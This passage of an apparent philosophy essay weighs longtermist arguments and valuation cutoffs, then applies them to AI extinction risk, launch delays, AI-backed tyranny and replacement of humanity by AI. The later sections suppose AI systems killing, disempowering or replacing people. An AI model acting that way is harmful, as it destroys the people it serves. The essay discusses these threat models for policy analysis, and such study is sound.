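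In his second argument, he tries to show this with stories in which longtermist reasoning supports terrible plans. In one of them, humanity is almost certain to destroy itself and many other species within 10,000 years. Suppose Earth is worth X a year with humans, a hundredth of X without them, and a two-hundredth of X after such a catastrophe. The next billion years would be worth about 10 million X if people stopped having children now and died out peacefully, but about 5 million X if they carried on until the catastrophe.

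The answer changes if humanity has more than about a 0.5 percent chance of lasting the whole billion years. Schwitzgebel expects this reply and answers that, if humans were gone, the descendants of dolphins might develop a peaceful civilisation without dangerous technology. He would bet on them to outlast us. His point is that the comparison then depends on two probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

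In the other story, someone starts a nuclear war to teach humanity a lesson. The war has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but otherwise it makes the survivors more careful, which cuts the risk of extinction from 2 to 1.9 percent a century. Overall, the war raises humanity's chance of surviving the next 10,000 years from 13.3 to 14 percent. This story is less convincing because extinction would be permanent, while the war improves the odds only if the survivors stay more careful for over 5,000 years, and they would probably forget the lesson much sooner.

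In the third argument, Schwitzgebel grants that we might know which actions are more likely to help, but points out that a donation made today can benefit people in a billion years only if a very long chain of events goes the right way. If, optimistically, the chain has a 10 percent chance of surviving each million years, its chance of surviving a billion years is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even the prospect of a trillion extra happy lives would then add practically nothing to the donation's expected value. He compares this with voting in an election of ten million people, where a single vote has perhaps a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result. He thinks it would be strange to claim nearly as much influence over the year one billion.

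A negligible effect could still break a tie between two otherwise equal options, so this argument doesn't quite show that such effects count for nothing. He adds that thinking about such remote effects takes time, can lead to mistakes, and may lead people to undervalue those who are suffering now. If the expected benefit is a quadrillionth of a life, these drawbacks may outweigh it after even a moment's thought. This gives a sensible cutoff for making decisions without claiming that distant lives have less value.

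Schwitzgebel allows one exception to this unpredictability. If we could obliterate the Earth, he says, it would be reasonable to think that doing so would make the distant future much worse. He doesn't know how far ahead the value of our other actions becomes unpredictable. He suggests some point between a thousand and a billion years from now, which leaves open whether we can predict it a million years ahead.

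### How fast effects fade

A simple example shows how an effect can fade without any cutoff. Suppose a city bans drilling into its groundwater, and the ban does the same amount of good in every year that it makes a difference. Each year there is a 0.1 percent chance that it stops making a difference, either because a later council repeals it or because a later council would have passed the same ban anyway. The chance that it still matters after t years is 0.999 to the power t. Adding this up over all future years gives

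1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + 0.999³ + … = 1/0.001 = 1,000

The ban's expected effect is therefore worth a thousand years of its benefits. The chance that it still matters is 37 percent after 1,000 years and about one in 22,000 after 10,000 years. A pure time preference of 0.1 percent a year would give the same weights, but these reflect only the chance that the ban still makes a difference. Ignoring everything after the first 10,000 years would barely change the total, so the council doesn't need a cutoff.

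But suppose the council thinks there is a 99 percent chance that the rate is 0.1 percent a year and a 1 percent chance that it is only one in a million. The expected effect is then worth about 11,000 years of benefits, 10,000 of which come from the unlikely case in which the ban lasts. A cutoff after 10,000 years would remove nine tenths of the total. A cutoff is therefore a serious mistake unless the effects are certain to fade fast, in which case it is harmless.

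Tarsney builds a model like this to compare two ways for a philanthropist to spend $1 million. One is public health in poor countries, which he takes to provide 10,000 extra years of healthy life, based on figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell. The other is research to prevent pandemics that could destroy civilisation. He counts only its benefits after the first thousand years, and its expected value is

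p × (the sum over all later years of V(t) × e⁻ʳᵗ)

Here p is how much the research raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists in a thousand years, and V(t) is how much better year t is if one does. The rate r is the expected number of cancelling events per year, such as a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation we saved, or the arrival of another civilisation that would have replaced ours. The factor e⁻ʳᵗ is the chance that no such event has happened by year t.

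He chooses a very low value for p. He assumes that if everyone alive worked only on humanity's survival for the next thousand years, they could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is one in 50 trillion. He then considers two possible futures. In the first, humanity stays on Earth for up to 500 million years, with six billion healthy people at a time. The grant then buys about an hour of healthy life, in expectation, for every year that its effect lasts. In the second, people begin to settle the galaxy in a thousand years, spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and reach an average of 300 million people per star.

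This table gives the value of the research grant as a multiple of the value of the public health grant:

| Cancelling events per year | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

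If humanity settles space, research does more good as long as cancelling events happen less than about once every 7,400 years (r below 0.000135). If it stays on Earth, they must happen less than once every 83 million years (r below 0.000000012). Tarsney finds the first condition plausible and the second extremely demanding. The rate matters so much in the space case because an effect that lasts ten times as long can also spread ten times as far in every direction, possibly reaching a thousand times as many stars. Its expected value can therefore rise 10,000-fold.

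These thresholds also depend heavily on p. The estimates Tarsney mentions range from his own, one in 50 trillion, to one in 10 million. With a p of one in 10 million, research would be the better choice even if humanity stayed on Earth and cancelling events came once a century. He uses the low figure to make the test hard for longtermism. A reader who trusts the higher estimate can reach his conclusion without assuming that humanity will settle space, but she has to believe that $1 million can noticeably change humanity's odds of survival a thousand years from now.

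The model also shows that the argument about long chains of events doesn't rule out large effects over the next few million years. A 10 percent chance of surviving each million years means a little over two cancelling events per million years. At that rate, the research grant is more than 33,000 times as good as the public health grant if humanity settles space, almost entirely because of the first few million years. Even if Schwitzgebel is right that nothing we do will matter in a billion years, effects around the year one million can still be the main reason to choose one grant over the other. Tarsney leans towards a longtermism concerned with the next thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

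### Small chances of stability

Nobody knows the right rate for cancelling events, so Tarsney considers giving optimistic assumptions a small probability. Suppose there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will settle space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events would be as rare as one in a million years. The chance of both is then at least one in a million. Multiplying that by the 47 million in the table gives the research grant at least 47 times the expected value of the public health grant, even if the research grant is worthless in every other case.

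If we also allow small chances of faster travel and of vast numbers of digital minds around each star, the multiple rises to 160 billion. One of the paper's reviewers objected that these possibilities might have a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks such a low figure is overconfident, since both seem physically possible, but he admits the evidence doesn't settle it.

This result relies on very small probabilities. The 47-fold advantage depends on the grant making the difference to humanity's survival (one in 50 trillion) and on the future being both vast and stable (one in a million). The chance of both is about one in 50 quintillion. Tarsney suggests measuring this reliance by ignoring the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and raising that probability until the public health grant comes out ahead. On pessimistic assumptions, ignoring outcomes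 with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ might be enough. On optimistic ones, we might have to ignore 10⁻⁸ or more, and giving weight to probabilities that large is harder to dismiss as fanatical caution. Tarsney considers the worry serious and leaves it open.

This all assumes that civilisation's survival would be good. Civilisation might persist for millions of years while swinging between freedom and tyranny, in which case saving it could have an expected value close to zero. Tarsney replies that the good and bad would have to balance almost exactly, which would be a strange coincidence. That is a fair answer to someone who claims to know that the total is near zero, but a more thorough sceptic says that we have no idea what the total is.

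### When nobody knows which way the effects go

In a 2000 paper, the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit named Richard who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. Richard spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost anything we do changes who is born, so our own actions may have consequences on the same scale, and we can't foresee them any more than Richard could. Lenman concluded that if the rightness of an action depends on all its consequences, we are clueless about which actions are right.

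Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many of these cases pose no problem. Before Richard decides, sparing the woman is as likely to prevent a tyrant as to produce one. The unforeseeable effects therefore cancel out in expectation, and the foreseeable effect, saving her life, should decide the matter. The same reply works for most of the ripple effects in the washout argument.

Greaves thought other cases were much harder. Malaria nets save children, which changes the size of the population, and there are serious reasons to expect this both to help later generations and to harm them. These reasons aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out. She calls this complex cluelessness.

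Suppose a charity will save 1,000 lives this year and will also make the far future either better or worse by the equivalent of a billion lives. The evidence is so mixed that the donor can say only that the chance of an improvement is somewhere between 49 and 51 percent. The expected effect on the far future is then anywhere from 20 million lives lost to 20 million saved, and the 1,000 lives hardly shift this range. She has no grounds for treating the effect on the far future as nearly zero, and if she has to count it, she can't tell whether to donate.

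Complex cluelessness threatens to leave us with no advice about anything, including malaria, so it does not by itself give us a cutoff. Schwitzgebel suggests that we might set the odds of help and harm at exactly 50 percent, assume that an action's total effect over a billion years equals its near-term effect unless we have good evidence otherwise, or give up on calculating effects that far ahead. The first would work, but ignorance is an odd basis for such an exact figure, and he points out that odds of just 50.1 to 49.9 would let the far future dominate the calculation again. A supporter of a cutoff wants the second rule, but it needs a defence.

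In 2025, Sylvester Kollin and colleagues proposed a rule called bracketing, under which we set aside the consequences we are clueless about and choose by the rest. The donor could then ignore the far future and save the 1,000 lives. This is probably the best form of the argument from unpredictability, because it gives a reason why the far effects shouldn't decide the matter even if they are enormous.

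The main difficulty is how to group the consequences. If the donor groups them by century, she can count this century's and ignore the rest. If she treats everything that follows from a larger population as one consequence, she may have to ignore some near effects too, such as crowded schools in ten years. The rule also sets no single cutoff date for all decisions. The donor may be clueless about the effects of malaria nets after 200 years, but the council has a fairly good idea that a poison leak would harm the people living above it, whenever it happens.

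### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A person facing ordinary uncertainty can list the possible outcomes and give each one a probability. If she faces complex cluelessness, she can still list them but can't weigh them. Some recent critics, including Joe Roussos and Anthony DiGiovanni, stress a further problem called unawareness, meaning that the list is incomplete. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help people a thousand years later could not have given any probability to antibiotics or nuclear weapons, because she had never thought of them.

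Greaves and MacAskill discuss this problem in the later version of their paper, where they imagine medieval longtermists who try to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and overlook the value of science. They reply that every decision relies on a simplified picture of the world, and that a choice can be rational given what we know even if we would choose differently after learning more. This is true of many decisions. Someone choosing a present for an old friend doesn't need to worry about possibilities she hasn't thought of, because they are unlikely to change which present is best.

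It is less convincing about the far future, where new considerations have repeatedly changed the answer. Bostrom's count of wasted stars seems at first to be a reason for haste, but then a reason for safety once we consider extinction. Other civilisations could make our extinction matter more or less, depending on how good they are. All of these points are only decades old, so it would be surprising if the list were complete, and the next consideration could reverse the conclusion again.

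Their other reply is to add "something we haven't thought of" to the list and give it a probability and a value. The probability is hard to choose, and the value is harder. There are reasons to set it below or above zero, even though zero might seem neutral. New technologies have often had unexpected harms, which suggests a negative value, but we may also notice reasons for leaving things alone more quickly than reasons to act, which would suggest a positive one. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin suggest learning from similar decisions in the past. An engineer can do this with bridges, because many have behaved in ways their builders didn't expect, but nobody has a collection of decisions whose effects are known after a million years.

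Longtermists can answer that this unpredictability is a reason to keep our options open. If humanity survives, later people will know more than we do and can decide what to do with the future. This is the longtermists' best reply, since it doesn't require us to foresee what later people will discover. But it requires some confidence that their knowledge will usually lead them to better choices, and that our efforts to prevent extinction won't accidentally make it more likely. The reply gives no reason to protect later people to someone who finds the future's overall value impossible to judge, because giving them more options is good only if we can expect them to do more good than harm.

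Unawareness also limits our predictions about times well before the year one million. Schwitzgebel thinks we should still make humble guesses about the next thousand years, but he asks how well a medieval scholar could have foreseen how farming improvements or the Song dynasty's reunification of China would affect the following thousand years. The scholar would have done badly, even though a thousand years is only the "medium term" that most critics of longtermism still want to count.

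### The record of long-range forecasts

The evidence on forecasting accuracy covers years and decades. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, ran a large study of political experts' forecasts, mostly over one to five years. He later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Tarsney points out that it was still clearly better than chance at five years. He also cites research showing that economic forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look, and a 2013 study in which long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses.

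A small part of Tetlock's project looked further ahead. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions that participants made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years participants judged how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders. To give forecasters a fair chance, the researchers chose topics where change was slow but not too rare, affecting between 5 and 25 percent of cases over 25 years. They used only exercises with at least 25 forecasters who each made at least 25 forecasts.

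They compared specialists, who had postgraduate training in the subject and saw it as central to their work, with generalists. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* explains that one of their measures runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfectly separating the cases that changed from those that didn't. In the short run, specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders.

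The results depended partly on luck. The specialists' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. They also acknowledge small samples, a crude test of expertise, a flawed probability scale and too little time for participants to think. They had hardly expected to find any skill at 25 years, and they say it is surprising that they found anything worth publishing.

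Their study also points out a common mistake about risk over long periods. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent every year, the chance of at least one war in a century is 63 percent. Some people add the yearly risks and answer 100 percent, while others average them and answer 1 percent. Earlier research found that people tend to underestimate how quickly risks build up. If people make this mistake over a century, they will make a far larger one about an effect that has to last a million years, so there is good reason to distrust anyone's gut feeling that a reform will last.

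*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, calls these medium-term predictions on two slow-moving topics. Evidence about longer periods is scarce. In a review for Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder then called Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found only a few systematic studies of the accuracy of forecasts that looked ahead ten years or more, all with serious limitations. Many old forecasts are too vague to tell whether they came true. Better experiments are possible, but researchers would have to wait at least a decade for each result.

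We can't infer much from this about centuries, let alone the year one million. Tarsney's far future begins 1,000 years from now, and 25 years is only a fortieth of that. Extrapolating wouldn't help, because curves that fit the results at 5, 10 and 25 years equally well would give completely different values at 1,000 years. The forecasters were also predicting what would happen, whereas a philanthropist has to predict what difference her own action will make. Someone might correctly foresee that a country will build a bomb without having any idea how to prevent it.

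The failures don't prove that every distant effect is unpredictable either. A forecaster who can't predict which countries will have nuclear weapons in 2050 can still predict that if humanity goes extinct, no country will have them and human beings won't evolve again. Some of the 1997 participants also gave probabilities of nuclear war over 50 and 100 years, which researchers will be able to finish scoring in 2097.

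## How a cutoff changes the value of reducing AI risk

Someone who trusts no forecast beyond 25 years can still worry about advanced AI, since many predictions put its arrival sooner. She can also worry about it while caring only about people already alive. Her valuation horizon affects how much she should give up to make AI safer in some decisions, but hardly matters in others.

### One percentage point

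Suppose a safety programme lowers the chance that AI will kill everyone by one percentage point. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the programme averts 80 million expected deaths. If later people count too, the benefit grows as the cutoff moves later. A steady population of eight billion people who each live 80 years has 100 million births a year, or 100 billion in a thousand years. The last column below assumes the programme costs $1 trillion.

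| Who counts | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 80 million | $12,500 |
| People born in the next 1,000 years | 100 billion | 1 billion | $1,000 |
| People born in the next billion years | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁵ | a tenth of a cent |

The last row assumes that humanity would survive the whole billion years if AI didn't kill it. Thorstad's risk calculations give some reason to doubt that.

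The first row alone justifies a lot of spending. US agencies value preventing one expected death at very roughly $10 million when they assess regulations. If the American government counted only its own 340 million people, the programme would avert 3.4 million expected deaths, worth $34 trillion at that rate, or about what the American economy produces in a year. We shouldn't take the $34 trillion literally, because the $10 million comes from what people pay to avoid much smaller risks, such as those of a dangerous job, and nobody can pay more than they have. But the programme would still be a bargain if a life were worth a tenth as much.

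A philanthropist might choose differently, because she can save a life for about $4,000 with bednets. Supposing that a trillion dollars could be spent on bednets at that rate, the programme does about a third as much good per dollar as bednets if she counts only living people, and four times as much if she counts the next thousand years.

The cutoff also matters when the reduction in risk is tiny. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that spending $1 billion on AI safety would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a one-in-100,000 chance of averting it would save 3,400 American lives in expectation, worth $34 billion, so even a government that gave no weight to future generations should spend the money. If the chance were only one in a billion, the same spending would save about a third of one American life in expectation, and that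 government should not fund it. But someone who counted the next billion years would still expect to save 100 million lives.

All this assumes that the danger is close. If AI were likely to kill everyone in 60 years rather than ten, a person who counted only people alive now would have much less reason to act, because most of today's adults would already be dead by then. A person who ignored everything after 50 years would have no reason to act, even though the victims would include her grandchildren.

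### Public spending without longtermism

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should rely on the case for protecting people alive today. They think the usual longtermist argument "overshoots". It supports doing more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, but it also supports reducing existential risk even when this requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation, so democratic governments can't use it to guide their policy.

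In the billion-year row, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save an expected 100 million future lives. A government that gave those lives full weight would have to make the cut even if it meant impoverishing everyone alive, which few voters would accept.

Standard cost-benefit analysis counts what citizens would pay to lower their own risk of death. Shulman and Thornley argue that it already implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They would also count what citizens would pay out of concern for others. Governments would then give the far future some weight, but only as much as living people choose.

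Many longtermists accept limits on what each generation owes, so they needn't demand such sacrifices. This makes the disagreement smaller in practice. But a government that accepted those limits would still need to decide how much to spend, and cost-benefit analysis provides a way to do that. The method is less helpful for a measure that does very little for living people and a great deal for later ones, such as a sealed refuge from which a few hundred survivors could repopulate the Earth.

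In a 2024 paper, according to the summary in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The best duration depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If the AI also reduces deaths from other causes, the planner should accept much more risk. In a 2025 paper, Jones examined how much to spend on reducing the risk. According to the next study, both papers treat the development of AI as a one-off gamble, which leaves out the possibility that an AI could behave well for decades and then turn dangerous.

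### How patience changes the price

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, include that possibility. They ask how much risk a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people. They assume that consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without it. If AI takes over economic decisions and its goals match ours, growth might rise to 30 percent. If its goals don't match ours, humanity dies out, either immediately or later.

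The planner's welfare function is

u(C) = (C¹⁻ᶿ − 1)/(1 − θ)

Here C is consumption, measured so that 1 is the least a person can survive on, and θ does the same job as η in Ramsey's formula. When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so there is always more to gain. When θ is above 1, welfare approaches a ceiling, and growth soon stops adding much. Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5. These are some of their results for 30 percent growth:

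| Discount rate | Acceptable risk of immediate extinction (θ = 1) | The same (θ = 1.5) | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction (θ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 613 years |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 118 years |

In the most disturbing result, shown in the last column, the planner with a 3 percent discount rate would accept the certain death of everyone in 196 years in exchange for faster growth until then. Welfare after that date makes up only about 0.28 percent of the discounted total, so losing it is no worse than a 0.28 percent risk of losing everything now.

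Patience can raise or lower the acceptable risk of immediate extinction. Growiec and Prettner say that a more patient population would accept more risk, since the rewards of growth last a long time. Their figures support this when θ is 1, but at their preferred value of 1.5 the most patient planner accepts the least risk. Welfare has a ceiling in that case, and people will eventually come close to it with or without AI. AI only gets them there sooner, which matters less to someone who gives full weight to the centuries that follow.

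The choice of θ matters far more than the discount rate, and so does the assumed level of present consumption. The results imply that the model sets this at about 47,000 times the subsistence level. With θ at 1.5, people today would then have about 99.5 percent of the highest possible welfare, and unlimited wealth could raise their welfare by only about half a percent. If present consumption were 100 times subsistence, the acceptable risk at a 3 percent discount rate would be about 6 percent rather than 0.28 percent. The small figures are therefore weak evidence about how much risk to accept, unless one agrees that we already have nearly everything money can give us.

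Growiec and Prettner also calculate what share of its consumption society should be willing to give up, every year for ever, to remove the risk altogether. They use a θ of 1 here and describe the results as a lower bound. With 30 percent growth, the shares are:

| Risk removed | Discount rate 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction in 100 years | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 92% | 27% |
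| 10% chance of extinction now | nearly 100% | 98% | 87% | 81% |
| 1% chance now, then 1% chance in 50 years | 96% | 52% | 25% | 18% |

Time preference matters far more for a danger a century away than for one that is about to arrive. A minister who discounted at 5 percent a year and one who discounted at 1 percent would both pay almost anything to avoid a 10 percent chance of extinction this year, but they would disagree sharply about how much to spend on preventing an AI failure that was likely to happen a century from now.

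Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, citing an estimate that about $50 million went towards reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Their conclusion is plausible, but willingness to pay for lower risk doesn't show that more spending would lower it. A patient might be willing to give up a quarter of his income for a cure and still be right not to pay a clinic that doesn't have one. To decide how much to spend, we also need to know how much risk each extra billion dollars removes, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

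### Why the prospect of extinction makes people impatient

The threat of extinction can make a person give less weight to the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, m, with the yearly chance of human extinction, M. A selfish person discounts the future at roughly m + M, because either event would stop her from enjoying it.

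By contrast, a person who cares about her descendants as much as herself discounts only at M if births replace deaths. Her own risk of death, m, drops out because her family carries on without her, but M remains because extinction would end her family too.

With an 80-year life, m is about 1.25 percent. Suppose both people raise their estimate of M from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. The selfish person's discount rate rises from 1.35 percent to about 2.25 percent. The other person's rises tenfold, from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, so the value she places on the whole future falls from about 1,000 years of present welfare to about 100. This gives her less reason to plant an oak wood or pay for a sea wall.

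She may also have less reason to prevent extinction, which is the paradox in the title. Permanently cutting M by a hundredth of a percentage point adds 111 years to humanity's expected future if M is 0.1 percent, but only one year if M is 1 percent. This is close to Thorstad's result that pessimism can weaken the case for reducing risk, but the argument here comes from the theory of impatience.

But the paradox depends on the danger continuing forever, and the danger from AI might not. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone when it arrives, and very little risk afterwards. Every later year is 10 percent less likely to have people in it, but the year 2500 loses no weight relative to the year 2100. A far-sighted person who learned of this danger would therefore have no reason to become less far-sighted, and she would have more reason to act, because removing the danger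 would raise the value of the entire future by a ninth.

If the woman who stopped planting oaks learned that the danger had passed, she would immediately plan as far ahead as she did before, so her decision to stop doesn't reflect pure time preference.

### Delaying powerful AI

Spending on safety benefits both people alive today and people who live later, so their interests differ only over how much to spend. Delaying advanced AI to make it safer can bring those interests into conflict. If the AI would cure diseases and slow ageing, some people alive today would die before it arrived, while the extra safety would protect everyone who comes later.

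Bostrom examines this choice in his 2026 paper by counting only people who already exist. He suggests that launching superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

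(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Counting only living people still includes the distant future, since most of those 1,400 years lie beyond the next century. If we keep Bostrom's death rates but also ignore everything after 100 years, the acceptable risk falls from 97 to about 62 percent, and with a 30-year cutoff it falls to about 29 percent. In this model, a short time horizon therefore makes people more cautious about AI, while leaving out future generations makes them less cautious.

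Bostrom and *The Economics of p(doom)* both give the far future little or no weight in their main calculations, yet Bostrom accepts a 97 percent risk and *The Economics of p(doom)* accepts 0.28 percent. The figures differ because Bostrom expects AI to give people 1,360 extra years of life, which would add a great deal, while the paper expects faster growth, which adds little to the lives of people who are already comfortable.

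Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research steadily lowers the risk. He assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year before the launch, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. The table gives the best delay when research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, using figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Risk if launched today | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, life twice as good after AI |
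|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because the main benefit, centuries of extra life, comes late. But it can shorten the wait if life after AI would be much better, because an impatient person wants the improvement soon.

The assumed death rate makes these delays too short. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of those alive. A constant rate of 2.5 percent gives the right average lifespan, but it implies three times as many deaths over the next few years as will occur. With 0.8 percent in his formula, the best delay for a 20 percent risk, without discounting, is almost 11 years instead of eight months. The death rate among people now living will rise as they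 age, but not by enough over a decade to change this much. So the case for hurrying is weaker than it looks, even if we give no weight to future generations.

Including future generations would lengthen the delay much further. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and the chance that something else wipes us out while we wait is one in 10,000 a year. Another year of research is then worthwhile until the risk from AI has fallen to about one in 1,000. Starting from 20 percent, that takes about 50 years. Bostrom observes that very long delays can in theory be best on an impersonal view, as he argued in "Astronomical Waste".

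In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the position of Bostrom's paper accelerationist and abhorrent in the present circumstances. His alarm makes sense even without concern for future generations, since he is 58 and wonders whether AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's calculation can't show that he personally should worry less, because it compares averages over everyone alive. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while people who are young and comfortable have more reason to wait.

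### An extra year or two

Suppose AI companies agreed to delay powerful AI by one year, and the AI would otherwise have prevented every death in that year. The second assumption overstates the benefit of speed, since new medicines take years to test and reach people.

The delay would then lead to 62 million deaths. If only people now alive count, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to make up for those deaths. If everyone born in the next thousand years counts too, a reduction of 0.06 points is enough. If the cutoff is a billion years away, less than a ten-millionth of a point is enough. So if a year's delay lowered the risk by 0.3 points, someone who counted only the living should oppose it and someone who looked a thousand years ahead should support it, even if they agreed on every fact.

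A short pause may not divide them, though, if it comes at the right time. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then test that system and get its help. He therefore advises moving quickly to that point and then slowing down. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first few months, then 25 percent for a year, then 5 percent. Whether the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, the best pause for living people is 1.3 years.

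Their disagreement begins when that pause ends. By then, a risk that started at 50 percent would still be about 26 percent, and another year of research would lower it by only 1.3 percentage points. On Bostrom's assumptions, living people should now go ahead. A longtermist would strongly object, because there is still about a one-in-four chance of losing the entire future, and even slow progress in reducing that risk is worth waiting for.

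Bostrom also warns that a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or secret military programmes, or chips might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. These dangers matter on any time horizon, but the horizon affects how we judge a permanent ban. Such a ban would deprive living people of everything they hoped to gain from AI, whereas a longtermist would ask whether humanity could still flourish for millions of years without AI.

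Companies may have shorter horizons than the public. Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. He infers that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, a developer who would have waited at a 30 percent risk might launch as soon as a new technique cut it to 15 percent, whereas a developer who cared about later generations would use the technique and keep working to lower the risk.

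### Surviving under bad rule, or being replaced

Besides killing everyone, AI could leave people alive but powerless, and the time horizon affects how bad that would be. Growiec and Prettner put permanent disempowerment in the same category as extinction. Bostrom counts only deaths, and says that on his assumptions the acceptable chance of launching a superintelligence with the wrong goals might be as high as 100 percent, because such a system might not kill everyone.

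Suppose that life under an AI-backed tyranny is half as good as life in a free society. Over the next century, the world would lose the equivalent of 50 good years under the tyranny, or 100 if humanity went extinct. Someone who ignores everything after that century will think the tyranny half as bad as extinction, and won't care whether it later collapses or lasts forever. Over a million years, the loss is still 50 years if the tyranny falls after a century, but 500,000 if it is permanent. A longtermist might therefore think a constitution that later generations could repeal is the most valuable safeguard of all, while someone who stops counting after a century would place no extra value on being able to repeal it.

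This changes if AI also extends lives. People who could expect to live for 1,400 years would have their own reasons to fear a regime that nobody could remove. Someone who counted only people alive today would then have to take lock-in seriously, because those people could have to live under it.

People with short time horizons can most easily overlook a slow decline. An AI might run the economy well for 80 years, then stop working after people had forgotten how to run it themselves. Growiec and Prettner include this scenario among the ways things could go wrong. A person with a 50-year horizon would count only the good years, and might vote for the system without being wrong about any of the facts.

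AI systems might also replace us. If they killed everyone to do it, a person who counted only the living would regard this as no different from any other way of dying. A longtermist would care what the systems' lives were like. If they were conscious and their lives went as well as our descendants' would have, the loss might be little more than the eight billion deaths, as it would be if a good alien civilisation took our place immediately. If they felt nothing, all the value of the future would be lost. A cutoff by date doesn't settle whether such beings count, because some of them could be alive next year.

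The replacement could also be gentle. People might live long and happy lives among the machines, have fewer and fewer children, and leave the Earth to them. Someone who cared only about people alive today would have no objection. A longtermist would again ask whether the machines were happy, and a person with the attachment to humanity that Scheffler describes would mourn the loss of humanity even if the machines were happy.

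## What AI forecasts must cover if the far future counts

Anyone who gives weight to the far future needs to know how likely AI is to cause some decisive event in the coming decades and how long the effects of that event would last. For example, a longtermist who asks whether the machines that replaced us would be happy is assuming that they would stay in charge, which is a separate forecast from whether they will replace us at all.

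Suppose two analysts agree that there is a 10 percent chance of an AI-backed tyranny taking over the world by 2060 and lasting at least a thousand years. One thinks it would then have an even chance of surviving each further thousand years, while the other puts that chance at 99.9 percent. The first analyst would expect such a tyranny to last about 2,000 years on average, and the second about a million. They could give identical answers to every survey question about this century and still differ by a factor of 500 in how many years of tyranny they expect.

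### Where the surveys stop

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert at 3 percent. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

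In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at major AI conferences how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent, and it was also 5 percent among other respondents who were asked only about the next 100 years. Respondents may expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they may have picked a small round number without thinking much about the deadline.

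More recent figures come from a panel that the Institute surveyed in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years:

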